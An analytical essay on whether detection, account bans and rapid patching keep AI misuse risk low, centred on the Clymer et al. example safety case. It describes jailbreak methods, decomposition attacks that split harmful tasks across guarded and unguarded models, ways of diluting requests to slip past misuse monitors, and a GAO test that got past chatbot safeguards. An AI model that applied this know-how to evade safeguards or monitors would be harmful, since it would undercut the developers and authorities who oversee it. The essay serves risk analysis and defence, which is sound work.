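# Detection, account bans and rapid patching in arguments that AI misuse risk is low

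## What it means to rely on response after release

Misuse of an AI system is its deliberate use to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious software, running a fraud or planning an attack. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them to refuse such requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. Some users get past both. Developers can still argue that the risk is low because they will notice the abuser, close the account and fix the weakness before serious harm occurs. This argument depends on how long an attacker needs compared with how long the developer takes to respond.

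### Filters and the ways around them

Most of these filters are classifiers, separate models that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless so that the system can block harmful content or flag it for review. They are usually smaller than the models they guard. When a biology classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fires, for example, a model with weaker biological skills answers the user instead, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, errors known as false positives.

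A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Explained*, Kumari describes jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character with no rules, hide a request in coded language or odd spellings, or approach the forbidden subject gradually. Microsoft named the gradual approach Crescendo and said the method could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a simple procedure that turns any question into a prompt the model responds to just as it would without safeguards. Breadth matters because serious harm rarely takes only one request. An attacker has to follow a pathway, the sequence of steps that turns AI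 help into real damage, and someone with only narrow jailbreaks may have to find a new one at each step.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company says it aims, with its partners, to find the major jailbreaks and fix them before malicious actors can use them.

Outside testing supports the concession. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its red team, a group that attacks safeguards to test them, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that jailbreaking was getting harder in some cases. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

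A second obstacle would remain even if nobody ever found another jailbreak, because a security consultant and a criminal hacker may type the same request. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic writes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier that reads only the text has little evidence of either. For Fable 5, the company chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A developer could keep widening that margin, but would block more honest users' requests each time.

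### "No one gets through" and "we stop them in time"

Developers and researchers increasingly set out their reasoning about such risks in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not cause more than a threshold amount of expected large-scale harm. This claim can hold even if a few jailbreaks succeed. The paper uses a mathematical model to estimate uplift, which is the increase the AI system causes in an attacker's chance of success or in expected harm. Anthropic argued in 2025 that it would repair jailbreaks fast enough to keep the risk low.

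Arguments of this sort claim that the developer stops attackers who get through in time. They do not claim that no one gets through, which a single working jailbreak would refute. They can hold however many jailbreaks work, provided that two conditions are met. First, for attackers who could do serious damage, the response window *R* must be shorter than *H*, where *R* is the time from the first harmful use to the moment a ban, patch or other response takes effect, and *H* is the time over which an attacker needs the AI's help. Second, an attacker whom the developer has stopped must stay stopped, or at least lose so much time that he gives up.

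This claim is more modest but harder to check, because it depends on *H* and on attackers' willingness to start again after a ban, which are both facts about attackers. A red team that looks for jailbreaks, whether for an afternoon or six months, teaches the developer something about its own product.

A recent American test bears differently on the two claims. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four products supplied usable information, two for a car bomb and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got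 around them with common techniques. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

That refutes "no one gets through" for these four products as they stood in the spring. Whether anyone could have stopped the attacker in time depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is having the plan, the suspension came too late to help. If the harm is the attack itself, a real attacker would still have had to buy materials and visit the site, and the police might have stopped him before he finished if someone had reported him. A ban would not have helped at that point, because he already had the plan.

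The test also has limits as evidence of risk. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's objections that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and captured only one point in time. Anthropic also doubted that the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO had not compared the two, so its test showed that users could get harmful help from the chatbots but not whether that help gave them any uplift.

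### Removing a user and removing a technique

A developer's response after release has three parts, all of which depend on detecting the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

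Detection identifies a user or a technique but does not by itself stop either. Some detection happens while the model is answering. The rest is offline monitoring, which analyzes usage after the answer has been sent and can use slower, stronger tools than real-time blocking allows. Reviewing many conversations together can expose a project whose individual requests seem innocent, but only if the conversations were kept. Anthropic keeps none for some customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a tool that flags misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stay in their own cloud. The tool has been in public beta since November 2026.

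Account enforcement acts on the user. It ranges from warnings, restrictions and suspensions to bans and, in serious cases, reports to the authorities. A ban cuts off the abuser's access to that account regardless of the method they used, but the method still works for everyone else.

In rapid patching, the developer changes the classifiers or the model soon after someone finds a jailbreak, so that the jailbreak stops working. This blocks the technique even for people the developer has never identified, which a ban cannot do. But the abuser can still look for another way around the safeguards, and a patch does not stop a user who never needed a jailbreak because his requests looked harmless from the start.

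Suppose ten people learn of the same jailbreak from a forum and the developer identifies one of them. Banning him leaves the other nine free to use the jailbreak, while patching it stops all ten from using it but leaves them their accounts. Each measure covers a gap left by the other, so a quick patch should not be counted as evidence that the developer has dealt with the users, nor a long list of bans as evidence that it has fixed the vulnerability. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* draws a similar distinction between safeguards that deny an attacker access to the system and those that withhold harmful behaviour from someone who already has access. It puts measures that keep both kinds working over time in a third class.

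### The stages of the response window

The response window begins with the first harmful use. Usually nobody at the company knows this at the time, and investigators can work out when it began only later, from logs.

The next step is the first signal, which may be a classifier's flag, a pattern in offline monitoring, a researcher's report or a call from the police. A signal is rarely proof. The base rate of misuse (the share of users or requests that are malicious) is low, so even a good classifier will flag many harmless people. A person therefore usually has to review the case before the company does anything drastic. A fully automatic system would be faster but would wrongly ban more people.

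Someone then has to decide what to do, including how urgently to fix a jailbreak. Until recently, companies had no common scale for that urgency. Anthropic has drafted one that runs from 0 to 4. Two of its four criteria concern speed: how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released the first version of a shared framework.

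Once a developer has decided how to respond, it bans the account, patches the vulnerability or does both, then checks that the response worked. This check is easy to overlook because it comes after the response, but if a slight rewording revives the jailbreak or the abuser returns under another name, the window for misuse never closed. Safeguards can also weaken later as new jailbreaks develop, so the AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess them regularly. Some laws require part of this work through post-market monitoring, a provider's legal duty to collect and act on evidence about a product's risks after release.

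A promise to respond quickly usually covers only some of these stages. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic undertakes to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", so the commitment applies only after a signal has arrived and the severity has been confirmed. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month, which the main text also counts from when the developer identifies the rising risk, although a footnote includes the time taken to notice it.

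Whether a patch arrives in time can depend more on how soon the developer detects the misuse than on how quickly it patches afterward. Suppose a man first uses a new jailbreak on day 0 and has all the help he needs by day 14. The developer gets its first signal on day 20, an analyst confirms the misuse on day 21, managers decide to patch on day 22, and the patch goes live on day 23. Patching instantly after the decision would have saved only one day, and the patch would still have been eight days too late. If the signal had come on day 5 and each later step had taken just as long, the patch would have gone live on day 8, with six days to spare. The day 23 patch comes too late to stop this man, but it still protects against the next person who tries the same jailbreak.

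### Four questions for any case

Whether response after release keeps the risk low in a given case depends on the answers to four questions:

1. How long does the harm take?
2. How soon does the developer notice?
3. What does the attacker keep after the response?
4. How cheaply can the attacker return?

The argument that Clymer and colleagues make depends on how long harm takes. A month's delay in responding is tolerable if a novice has to spend months on the attempt, but it is too long if a universal jailbreak would let him cause large-scale harm in a few days. They leave such fast harms as an open problem. Harms that need only a handful of requests pose the same difficulty, and they also give the developer fewer chances to notice anything.

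A ban removes an attacker's access and a patch removes a method, but he keeps any answers he has copied, programs that already run and skills he has learned. Saying that he was "stopped" tends to hide this. Losing further help may cripple an attack that needs steady help over weeks, but the response removes nothing he still wants if the attack needs only a plan of a few pages that he already has.

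How hard it is to return depends on both the response and the person. A banned user needs another account, which may be new, borrowed or bought. An identity check, often called know-your-customer or KYC, verifies who a customer is before or during access and can make that account harder to get. A user whose jailbreak has been patched needs another jailbreak or another company's model. Anthropic's threat report describes sophisticated and persistent actors who continuously test the company's safeguards. A lost account may be a routine expense for a group with staff and money, but it might well lead a lone amateur to give up.

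Suppose a harmful project needs 60 days of AI help, the developer bans the attacker after every 10 days of use on average, and the attacker needs 3 days to get a new account. These figures are invented, and the example doesn't cover how much of the attacker's work survives each ban.

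## The 2025 example safety case that counts bans and daily patches

A ban can end an attacker's project or only delay it. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, assumed that a ban ends it. Written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, it also supposed for simplicity that making a biological weapon takes 100 queries to a model. If monitoring catches each query with a probability of 5 percent, the attacker gets through all 100 unnoticed with a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. The developer catches the attacker in the other 99.4 percent of cases.

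This arithmetic holds only if each query gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the attacker, but a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may well do so again. It also holds only if a banned attacker can't return. Redwood Research wanted customers of the biology service to show something like a passport, and the developer to refer offenders to the FBI. Without such barriers, the attacker can open another account. At a 5 percent catch rate, he loses an account every 20 queries on average, or five over the whole project, and each ban delays him only as long as it takes to get a new account.

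Clymer and colleagues built their example safety case of May 2025 around the delay that a ban causes an attacker. They ask how many attackers this delay will deter. The test results are imaginary, so the paper offers a method for estimating risk, not an estimate for any real product.

### The claims and their support

The imaginary developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, and checks customers' identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst offenders to the authorities. The developer pays a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls low enough that a novice might afford them. It updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours with the jailbreaks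 it has collected.

The attacker is a novice, someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 available. His project counts as an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it.

Clymer and colleagues arrange the argument as a tree of claims. They call an estimate conservative if it errs towards too much risk. Slightly shortened, the tree runs:

- **C0.** The assistant does not raise the risk above the threshold.
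  - **C1.** It can add to the risk only by helping novices along one pathway to harm.
  - **C2.** While the safeguards and procedures stay in place, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
    - **C2.1.** The developer corrects the deployment within one month of identifying a risk that is rising towards the threshold.
    - **C2.2.** The evaluations give a conservative bound on the risk one month ahead.
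      - **C2.2.1.** The main red-team evaluation is conservative.
      - **C2.2.2.** The evaluations of other safeguards, such as bans and rapid patching, are conservative.
      - **C2.2.3.** The uplift model is conservative about the current risk.
      - **C2.2.4.** The model also bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail.
    - **C2.3.** The bound is currently below the threshold.
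  - **C3.** The safeguards stay in place and stay effective.

The argument from quick response rests mainly on C2.1 and C2.2.2. The only support for C2.1 is the developer's policy of testing before and after release, and of improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the forecast risk passes the threshold. This policy is a promise, and a developer that had rehearsed and timed its response would have better evidence. A footnote recommends such drills. C2.2.2 covers both bans and patching in the paper's summary, but only the time lost to bans in the full argument, where patching is part of the main evaluation.

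Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that, in quantified safety cases generally, high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. They add that simple ways of combining the confidences often make the questionable assumption that the claims are independent. If C1, C2.1, the four parts of C2.2 and C3 were each 95 percent certain and independent, the probability that all seven hold would be about 70 percent. The true figure could well be higher, because at least four of the seven rest on expert judgement and would tend to be true or false together, but nobody can say how much higher.

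Clymer and colleagues defend C3 partly on the ground that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But safeguards can also be absent because they never covered a channel, as happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

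### Two red teams and a patching clock

For the main evaluation, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole pathway. Red-team members try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each member's results form a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

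The developer doesn't ban testers during the main evaluation, because losing accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores, which gives them a reason to avoid detection.

A second red team tries to get past the identity checks and obtain new accounts, to measure how much time to add for each lost account. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that testers cannot lawfully use, such as using a stolen identity. If a replacement account takes 3 days, a tester who spent 10 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost two accounts gets a score of 6 days and 10 hours.

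Clymer and colleagues think that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the supply of borrowed and stolen identities can change while the checks stay the same. The fraudulent accounts in the 2026 model-copying campaigns provide evidence of what a replacement account costs. That cost also depends on how hard the proof of identity is to imitate. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) derives a minimum amount of help that attackers can always get from a useful model if they can copy all the evidence of good intent that the safeguard relies on. An attacker can copy a professional's wording and request history more easily than a credential tied to a person.

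Patching needs a different correction. In deployment, the developer patches once a day. A real novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers before the next patch, because he spends the rest of the day on other work for the project. A tester with the same jailbreak could run through the entire list of requests in an afternoon, so the evaluation would show almost no benefit from patching. The developer therefore patches during the test every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Experts consider three the most a novice could benefit from in a day.

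If testers rarely find jailbreaks, there is little patching to observe. In that case, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, so that one discovery tests the patching process several times.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

The uplift model turns these times into an estimate of harm per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
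|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
| T, with density f_T(t) | How long a novice will work on an attempt | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
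| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time, with no safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | The red-team evaluations |

The risk without the assistant and the risk with the guarded assistant have the same form, and the uplift is the difference between them:

Risk_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

Risk_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

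Uplift = Risk_post − Risk_none

Each integral averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm.

A text version of the paper has p_pre instead of p_none in the first integral. This must be an error, either in the paper or in the conversion to text, because the definitions require p_none and using p_pre would make the uplift of any guarded assistant zero or negative.

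The remaining curve, p_post, comes from this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice takes time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, he needs extra time E(r) to reach the same point, where his chance of success is the same. If r/Q is 60 days and E(r) is 18 days, his chance on day 78 with the guarded assistant equals his chance on day 60 with the unguarded one. So in this model safeguards lengthen the project but never make it impossible, and the risk falls only because some people give up.

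### What six bans do to an attacker's patience

The model applies directly to the invented project that needs 60 days of AI help. If the attacker is banned after every 10 days of use, they are banned six times, and if each new account takes 3 days to set up, they lose 18 days. Suppose also that the time attackers keep trying before they give up is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, so the share still working after t days is exp(−t/60), and that everyone who lasts long enough succeeds.

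| Time lost per ban | Length of project | Share who persist | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 0.368 | – |
| 1 hour | 60.25 days | 0.366 | 0.4% |
| 3 days | 78 days | 0.273 | 26% |
| 7 days | 102 days | 0.183 | 50% |
| 23 days | 198 days | 0.037 | 90% |

All these figures are invented too, but they show that the result depends on how long each ban delays an attacker. Every row except the first has the same number of bans. If getting a new account takes an hour, six bans have almost no effect. Each ban has to delay an attacker by about a week to halve the number who succeed.

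Bans can reduce uplift by a larger percentage than they reduce success. Suppose the same project takes 120 days without AI. The share of people patient enough to finish it is exp(−2), or 0.135, and they would succeed without the assistant. The unguarded assistant then adds 0.233 to the success rate, and the assistant with 3-day bans adds 0.137, which is 41 percent less.

The effect of bans depends as much on attackers' patience as on the length of the delay. If attackers were willing to work for a year on average instead of 60 days, the same 18 lost days would deter only 5 percent of those who would otherwise have finished. If every attacker were willing to work for exactly 100 days, the bans would stop none of them, and if every attacker gave up after 70 days, the bans would stop them all. Clymer and colleagues leave the distribution of patience to experts' estimates. Red-team testing can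 show how long evasion takes, but paid testers can't show how long someone intent on mass harm would keep trying.

Using the average delay can also make bans look more effective than they are. The paper defines E(r) as a random quantity because some people evade safeguards faster than others. Suppose that nine attackers in ten have spare accounts and lose no time, while the tenth loses 180 days. The average is still 18 days, but the share who persist is now 0.333, and the bans have cut it by less than 10 percent. A developer that put the average into the equation would expect a 26 percent cut and so underestimate the risk.

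Patching also adds to E(r). *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, who also worked on the safety case, reports that jailbreaking some models had come to take seven hours. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Losing seven hours once is trivial in a 60-day project. But if a daily patch disables each jailbreak and the next one takes another seven hours, the attacker loses 420 hours, or 52.5 eight-hour working days. Even without bans, this delay reduces the share who persist to 0.153, well below the share who persist after six 3-day bans.

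That result holds only if patches work and new jailbreaks stay as hard to find as the first. Experiments in retraining filters have begun to measure this. The seven-hour figure is also for an expert. A novice might take much longer, or might copy a working jailbreak from a forum in minutes. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports some evidence that circumventing safeguards is coming to require fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them.

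### The three-month margin

The analysis so far assumes that the safeguards are as strong as the red teams measured. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a deployment many times to see what happens if the safeguards fail. Novices start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears at a chosen point. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards, and the risk rises and then levels off. In the paper's example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that restricts access within one month acts in time.

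The margin exists because the project remains slow even with unrestricted help. Someone who begins the invented project on the day the jailbreak appears still needs 60 days, but someone with only 20 days of work left finishes within the one-month grace period. The simulation accounts for such people by assuming that a novice keeps the chance of success he has already reached and then progresses at the rate expected without safeguards.

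The appendix gives pseudo-code for a single run, which appears to count earlier progress twice. The code finds the chance of success an attempt had reached when the jailbreak appeared, then moves forward from the equivalent point on the unguarded curve. The result is the total chance of success, which already includes the earlier progress, but the code adds that progress again. An attempt that had reached 4 percent and should now stand at 10 percent comes out at 14 percent. If the published curve came from code with this error, it overstates the risk, which would actually cross the threshold later than three months.

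The parameters are a larger source of uncertainty. The three-month figure comes from one set of example values, and Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month limit is itself arbitrary. The developer must also notice the jailbreak. If that takes ten weeks and the correction takes another month, the fix arrives at about day 100, after the risk has crossed the threshold.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts, though news of a working method might well encourage people to try. The uplift model assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more. If a novice could collect most of the answers he needs in the first weekend, restricting access after 30 days would be too late to affect him. The uplift model's assumption is more plausible for laboratory work, where he cannot know what will go wrong until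 it does, than for writing software.

### Attackers the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

Claim C1 limits the danger to novices. Redwood Research had considered a small team of people who were not top experts, which is already more than a single amateur with $30,000. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports five cases in which users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their biological research. Common Dreams adds that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful intent and closed the accounts as a precaution. The cases are weak evidence of attempted bioterrorism, but they suggest that some people who evade controls have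 scientific training. Such people may need less time and less help than the safety case assumes.

The model also measures an attacker's effort only in time, though money can replace time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by experts. With random search, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A novice with $30,000 and a comparable toolkit could pay the higher price more than a hundred times.

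Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one product can look for another that will help him. If a competitor's weakly guarded assistant is already available, p_none is higher, because an attacker can succeed without the developer's product. The measured uplift of that product then falls, and the safety case becomes easier to make although nobody is safer. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of product. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who give a strong, guarded model only the innocent-looking parts of a task and leave the openly harmful parts to a weak, unguarded one. They may never need to jailbreak the strong model, in which case E(r) for it would be close to zero.

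In the example safety case, the number of attempts, a, is fixed, and the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Murray and colleagues instead estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies their method to nine kinds of cyberattack and accounts for AI's effect on both numbers, as well as on the probability of success and the harm. Letting the number of attackers vary could change the conclusion. If the assistant increases the number of attackers by 50 percent, bans that cut the success rate by 26 percent still leave the total number of successful attacks 11 percent higher.

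Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent of each other. The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances whether or not the attempts are linked, so this assumption affects expected harm less than it might seem. It becomes a problem when attackers learn from each other, because one person's discovery then reduces E(r) for everyone.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports data from a game in which players defend accounts with written instructions and try to break into other players' accounts. In 27 percent of 12,531 breaches, the owner came back within a week. In 45 percent of those cases, the owner used the same family of attack on a third player within the week, and in 78 percent the owner changed the defence. The attacks succeeded against the breached account 52 percent of the time before the change and 22 percent after it, while their success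 rate against other players stayed at about 25 percent. Players in a game risk nothing by sharing or copying, so the rates will not carry over to criminals. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when a patch protects one product while the technique keeps circulating.

Some attackers may keep a discovery to themselves. The developer in the safety case relies on a permanent red team that also watches forums and black markets, and this works only for jailbreaks that somebody shows, sells or finds independently. An essay called *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it for a more capable model. Let h be the number of months after which the jailbreak has a 50 percent chance of still working, and τ the number of months in which model capability doubles. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

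(1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

and the best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. With the essay's τ of 4.3 months, an attacker should use a jailbreak at once if its half-life is under three months, but should save it for 13 months if its half-life is a year. The essay has well-funded groups in mind and gives no direct evidence that they stockpile jailbreaks. If they do, a red team could report steady safeguards until the release of a stronger model, and the forecast in C2.2 would be too low just when it mattered most.

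### Later use, and the problem of fast harms

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution whenever a conclusion is sensitive to its details. Choosing conservative values everywhere does not fully solve this, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms would burden developers unnecessarily. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the work, the AI Security Institute presents the approach as one of several and expects developers to adapt it. Clymer has modest hopes for safety cases. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* quotes him as expecting most of their value to come from "improving the clarity of researchers' thinking", and also warns that trying to build an argument for safety can encourage motivated reasoning.

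Other researchers have used parts of the approach or done similar work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the case. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) also treats jailbreaking as a process that takes time, and plots the probability that no jailbreak has succeeded after a given number of strategies. The curve counts strategies, not hours, so a developer would need to know how long each strategy takes before using such a curve to estimate E(r). Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a score meant to inform safety cases about the real-world threat from novices in biology.

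*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases about AI alignment rarely follow a system through its whole life, whereas safety engineers in other industries do. The misuse case is less open to this criticism than most, because it requires testing for as long as the product is on the market.

None of this solves the problem of harms that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave open. For fields with many routes to harm, they suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. They reason that users who cannot jailbreak the assistant for that task probably cannot do so for the others. This helps the developer choose what to test but does not provide more time to respond.

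Bans also help little against short projects, because the delay they cause shrinks with the length of the project. An attacker who needs 5 days of help, and is banned once per 10 days of use, loses half an account on average. If each account takes 3 days to replace, the average delay is 1.5 days, which deters about 2.5 percent of attackers if their mean patience is 60 days. The investigators from the Government Accountability Office had their attack plans in under 12 hours, far less than the two weeks at which the safety case begins to count an attempt.

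## Detecting misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests

A ban delays an attacker only after the developer has noticed them, and some attackers never send a request that looks harmful. In one scheme that OpenAI uncovered, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked its models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Any job-seeker might make the same requests, so OpenAI could detect the fraud only by looking at all the requests together and at who was applying.

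In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, first published as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a test of whether monitors can catch this kind of misuse, which they call a decomposition attack. A weak, unguarded model breaks the harmful task into innocent-looking questions, a strong, guarded model answers them, and the weak model assembles the answers. They measure uplift as the share of tasks the attacker completes this way minus the share the weak model completes alone.

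### Questions that only a guarded model could answer

Older test sets were of little use for this. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set about hazardous knowledge, so nobody would have needed to disguise them. Brown and colleagues therefore made harder and more harmful questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites multiple-choice questions from WMDP.
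2. Three strong models that are willing to answer must agree on the answer, which then serves as the key.
3. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet must refuse the question.
4. Weak models must get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Fifty biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions survived. The main text lists 4,800 candidates for the biology set, but the rounds in the appendix add up to 7,500. Either way, at most about 1 percent of the biology candidates survived.

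On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 percent of the time when asked directly, 18.7 percent under the best conventional jailbreak and 50.6 percent under decomposition. The published sample questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and the real uplift from GPT-5 is nearer 25 points than 50. Decomposition matters most against the models that refuse most reliably, and it had no such advantage with less guarded models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.0 percent under decomposition and 88.7 percent under the best jailbreaks.

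### Judging a history instead of a request

A stateful defence keeps a record of each user's past requests and uses it to assess the user. Brown and colleagues compared these defences with classifiers that assess one request at a time. They measured each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

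| Model | What it judges | AUC against decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Retraining Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, on examples of the attacks raised its AUC against ordinary jailbreaks to 0.89, but it reached only 0.76 against decomposition.

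The simplest stateful defence is a rolling window, in which the monitor reads as many of a user's latest requests as fit into its context. This works while a large share of them are harmful, but an attacker can push the revealing requests out of the window by sending enough ordinary ones in between. Brown and colleagues prevent this with a buffer. A classifier scores every request, the system keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history, and a model reads them together to decide whether to block the user.

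The gain from 0.71 to 0.86 is evidence that a history helps, at least when a capable model reads it. The paper's figures on false alarms are harder to interpret. When one in a hundred of an attacker's requests is harmful and the buffer is set to catch 90 percent of attackers, 13 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 1.5 percent for the single-request classifier at the same setting. Brown and colleagues also list "FPR" values of 87 and 98.5 percent, but in every row this number equals 1 minus the share of correct flags, so it is the share of flags that are wrong. They do not report the actual false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless users whom the monitor flags.

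Much of the buffer's advantage in this comparison, which Brown and colleagues consider dramatic, may come from counting users instead of requests. As harmful requests go from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, a classifier for single requests has fewer to find, so its share of correct flags is bound to fall. The buffer looks for harmful users, who do not become rarer when they dilute their requests. Its share of correct flags stays between 12 and 19 percent at every level of dilution, and changes little when the target for attackers caught rises from 90 to 99 percent. A monitor that flagged nearly everyone would produce the same pattern if 12 to 19 percent of the test users were attackers. In the most diluted case, only one request in 4,000 is harmful. The main experiment used histories of 10 to 400 requests, and if this one did too, most of its "attackers" had sent nothing harmful.

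The test was harder than real detection in one respect, because the harmless users sent fragments of WMDP questions, which resemble the harmful fragments far more than everyday traffic would. But the retrained classifier's training data included a fifth of the attack prompts, all written by the same model that wrote the rest. A real developer would not have that advantage, and attackers would be much rarer.

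### How weak signals add up

The simplest way to combine evidence about an account is to add up scores. For each request, the monitor estimates how many times more likely an attacker is to send it than a legitimate user. A ratio of 4 adds 2 points to the account's total, because 4 is 2², and a ratio of 8 adds 3. A request more typical of legitimate users subtracts points. The monitor sends the account for review when the total reaches 10, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 1,024 to 1.

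In this invented example, an attacker makes seven requests in ten days:

| Day | Request | Ratio | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyday question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Technical question | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | More specialised question | 4 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | Routine office task | 1/2 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Unusual next step after day 4 | 8 | +3 | 5 |
| 9 | Request for a detail few people need | 4 | +2 | 7 |
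| 10 | Question that links the earlier ones | 8 | +3 | 10 |

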